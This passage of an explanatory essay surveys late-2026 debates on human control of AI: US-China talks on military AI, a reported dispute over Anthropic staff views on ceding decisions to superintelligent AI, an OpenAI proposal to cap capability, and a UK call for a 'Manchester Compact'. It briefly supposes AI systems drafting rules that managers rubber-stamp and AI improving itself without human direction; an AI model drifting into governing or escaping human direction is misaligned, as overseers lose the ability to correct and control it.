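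The United States and China have discussed human control of military AI but have put little in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

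These phrases require little of anyone. A person counts as "involved" whether they approve each strike or only switched the system on that morning. The White House's written account of talks between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 is narrower but more specific, saying that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Governing a society and driving a car

A public argument among AI companies in late 2026 was similarly vague. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported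 keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

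The distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions many times a second, too fast for a passenger to approve, but people still write the traffic laws, license the cars and can order them off the road. Similarly, the billing company can leave individual requests to an AI approver and keep control of its policy. The distinction is harder to maintain in an office than on a road. If tired managers accept the rules an AI system drafts, the system has begun to take part in governing, even though each step looked like completing a task.

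Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their plan for AI companies to agree how far their systems may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal would limit how capable an AI approver could be, but a company could still give too many keys to an approver within that limit.

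On the same day, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, so the statement does not yet require any company to keep a person in charge of its keys.
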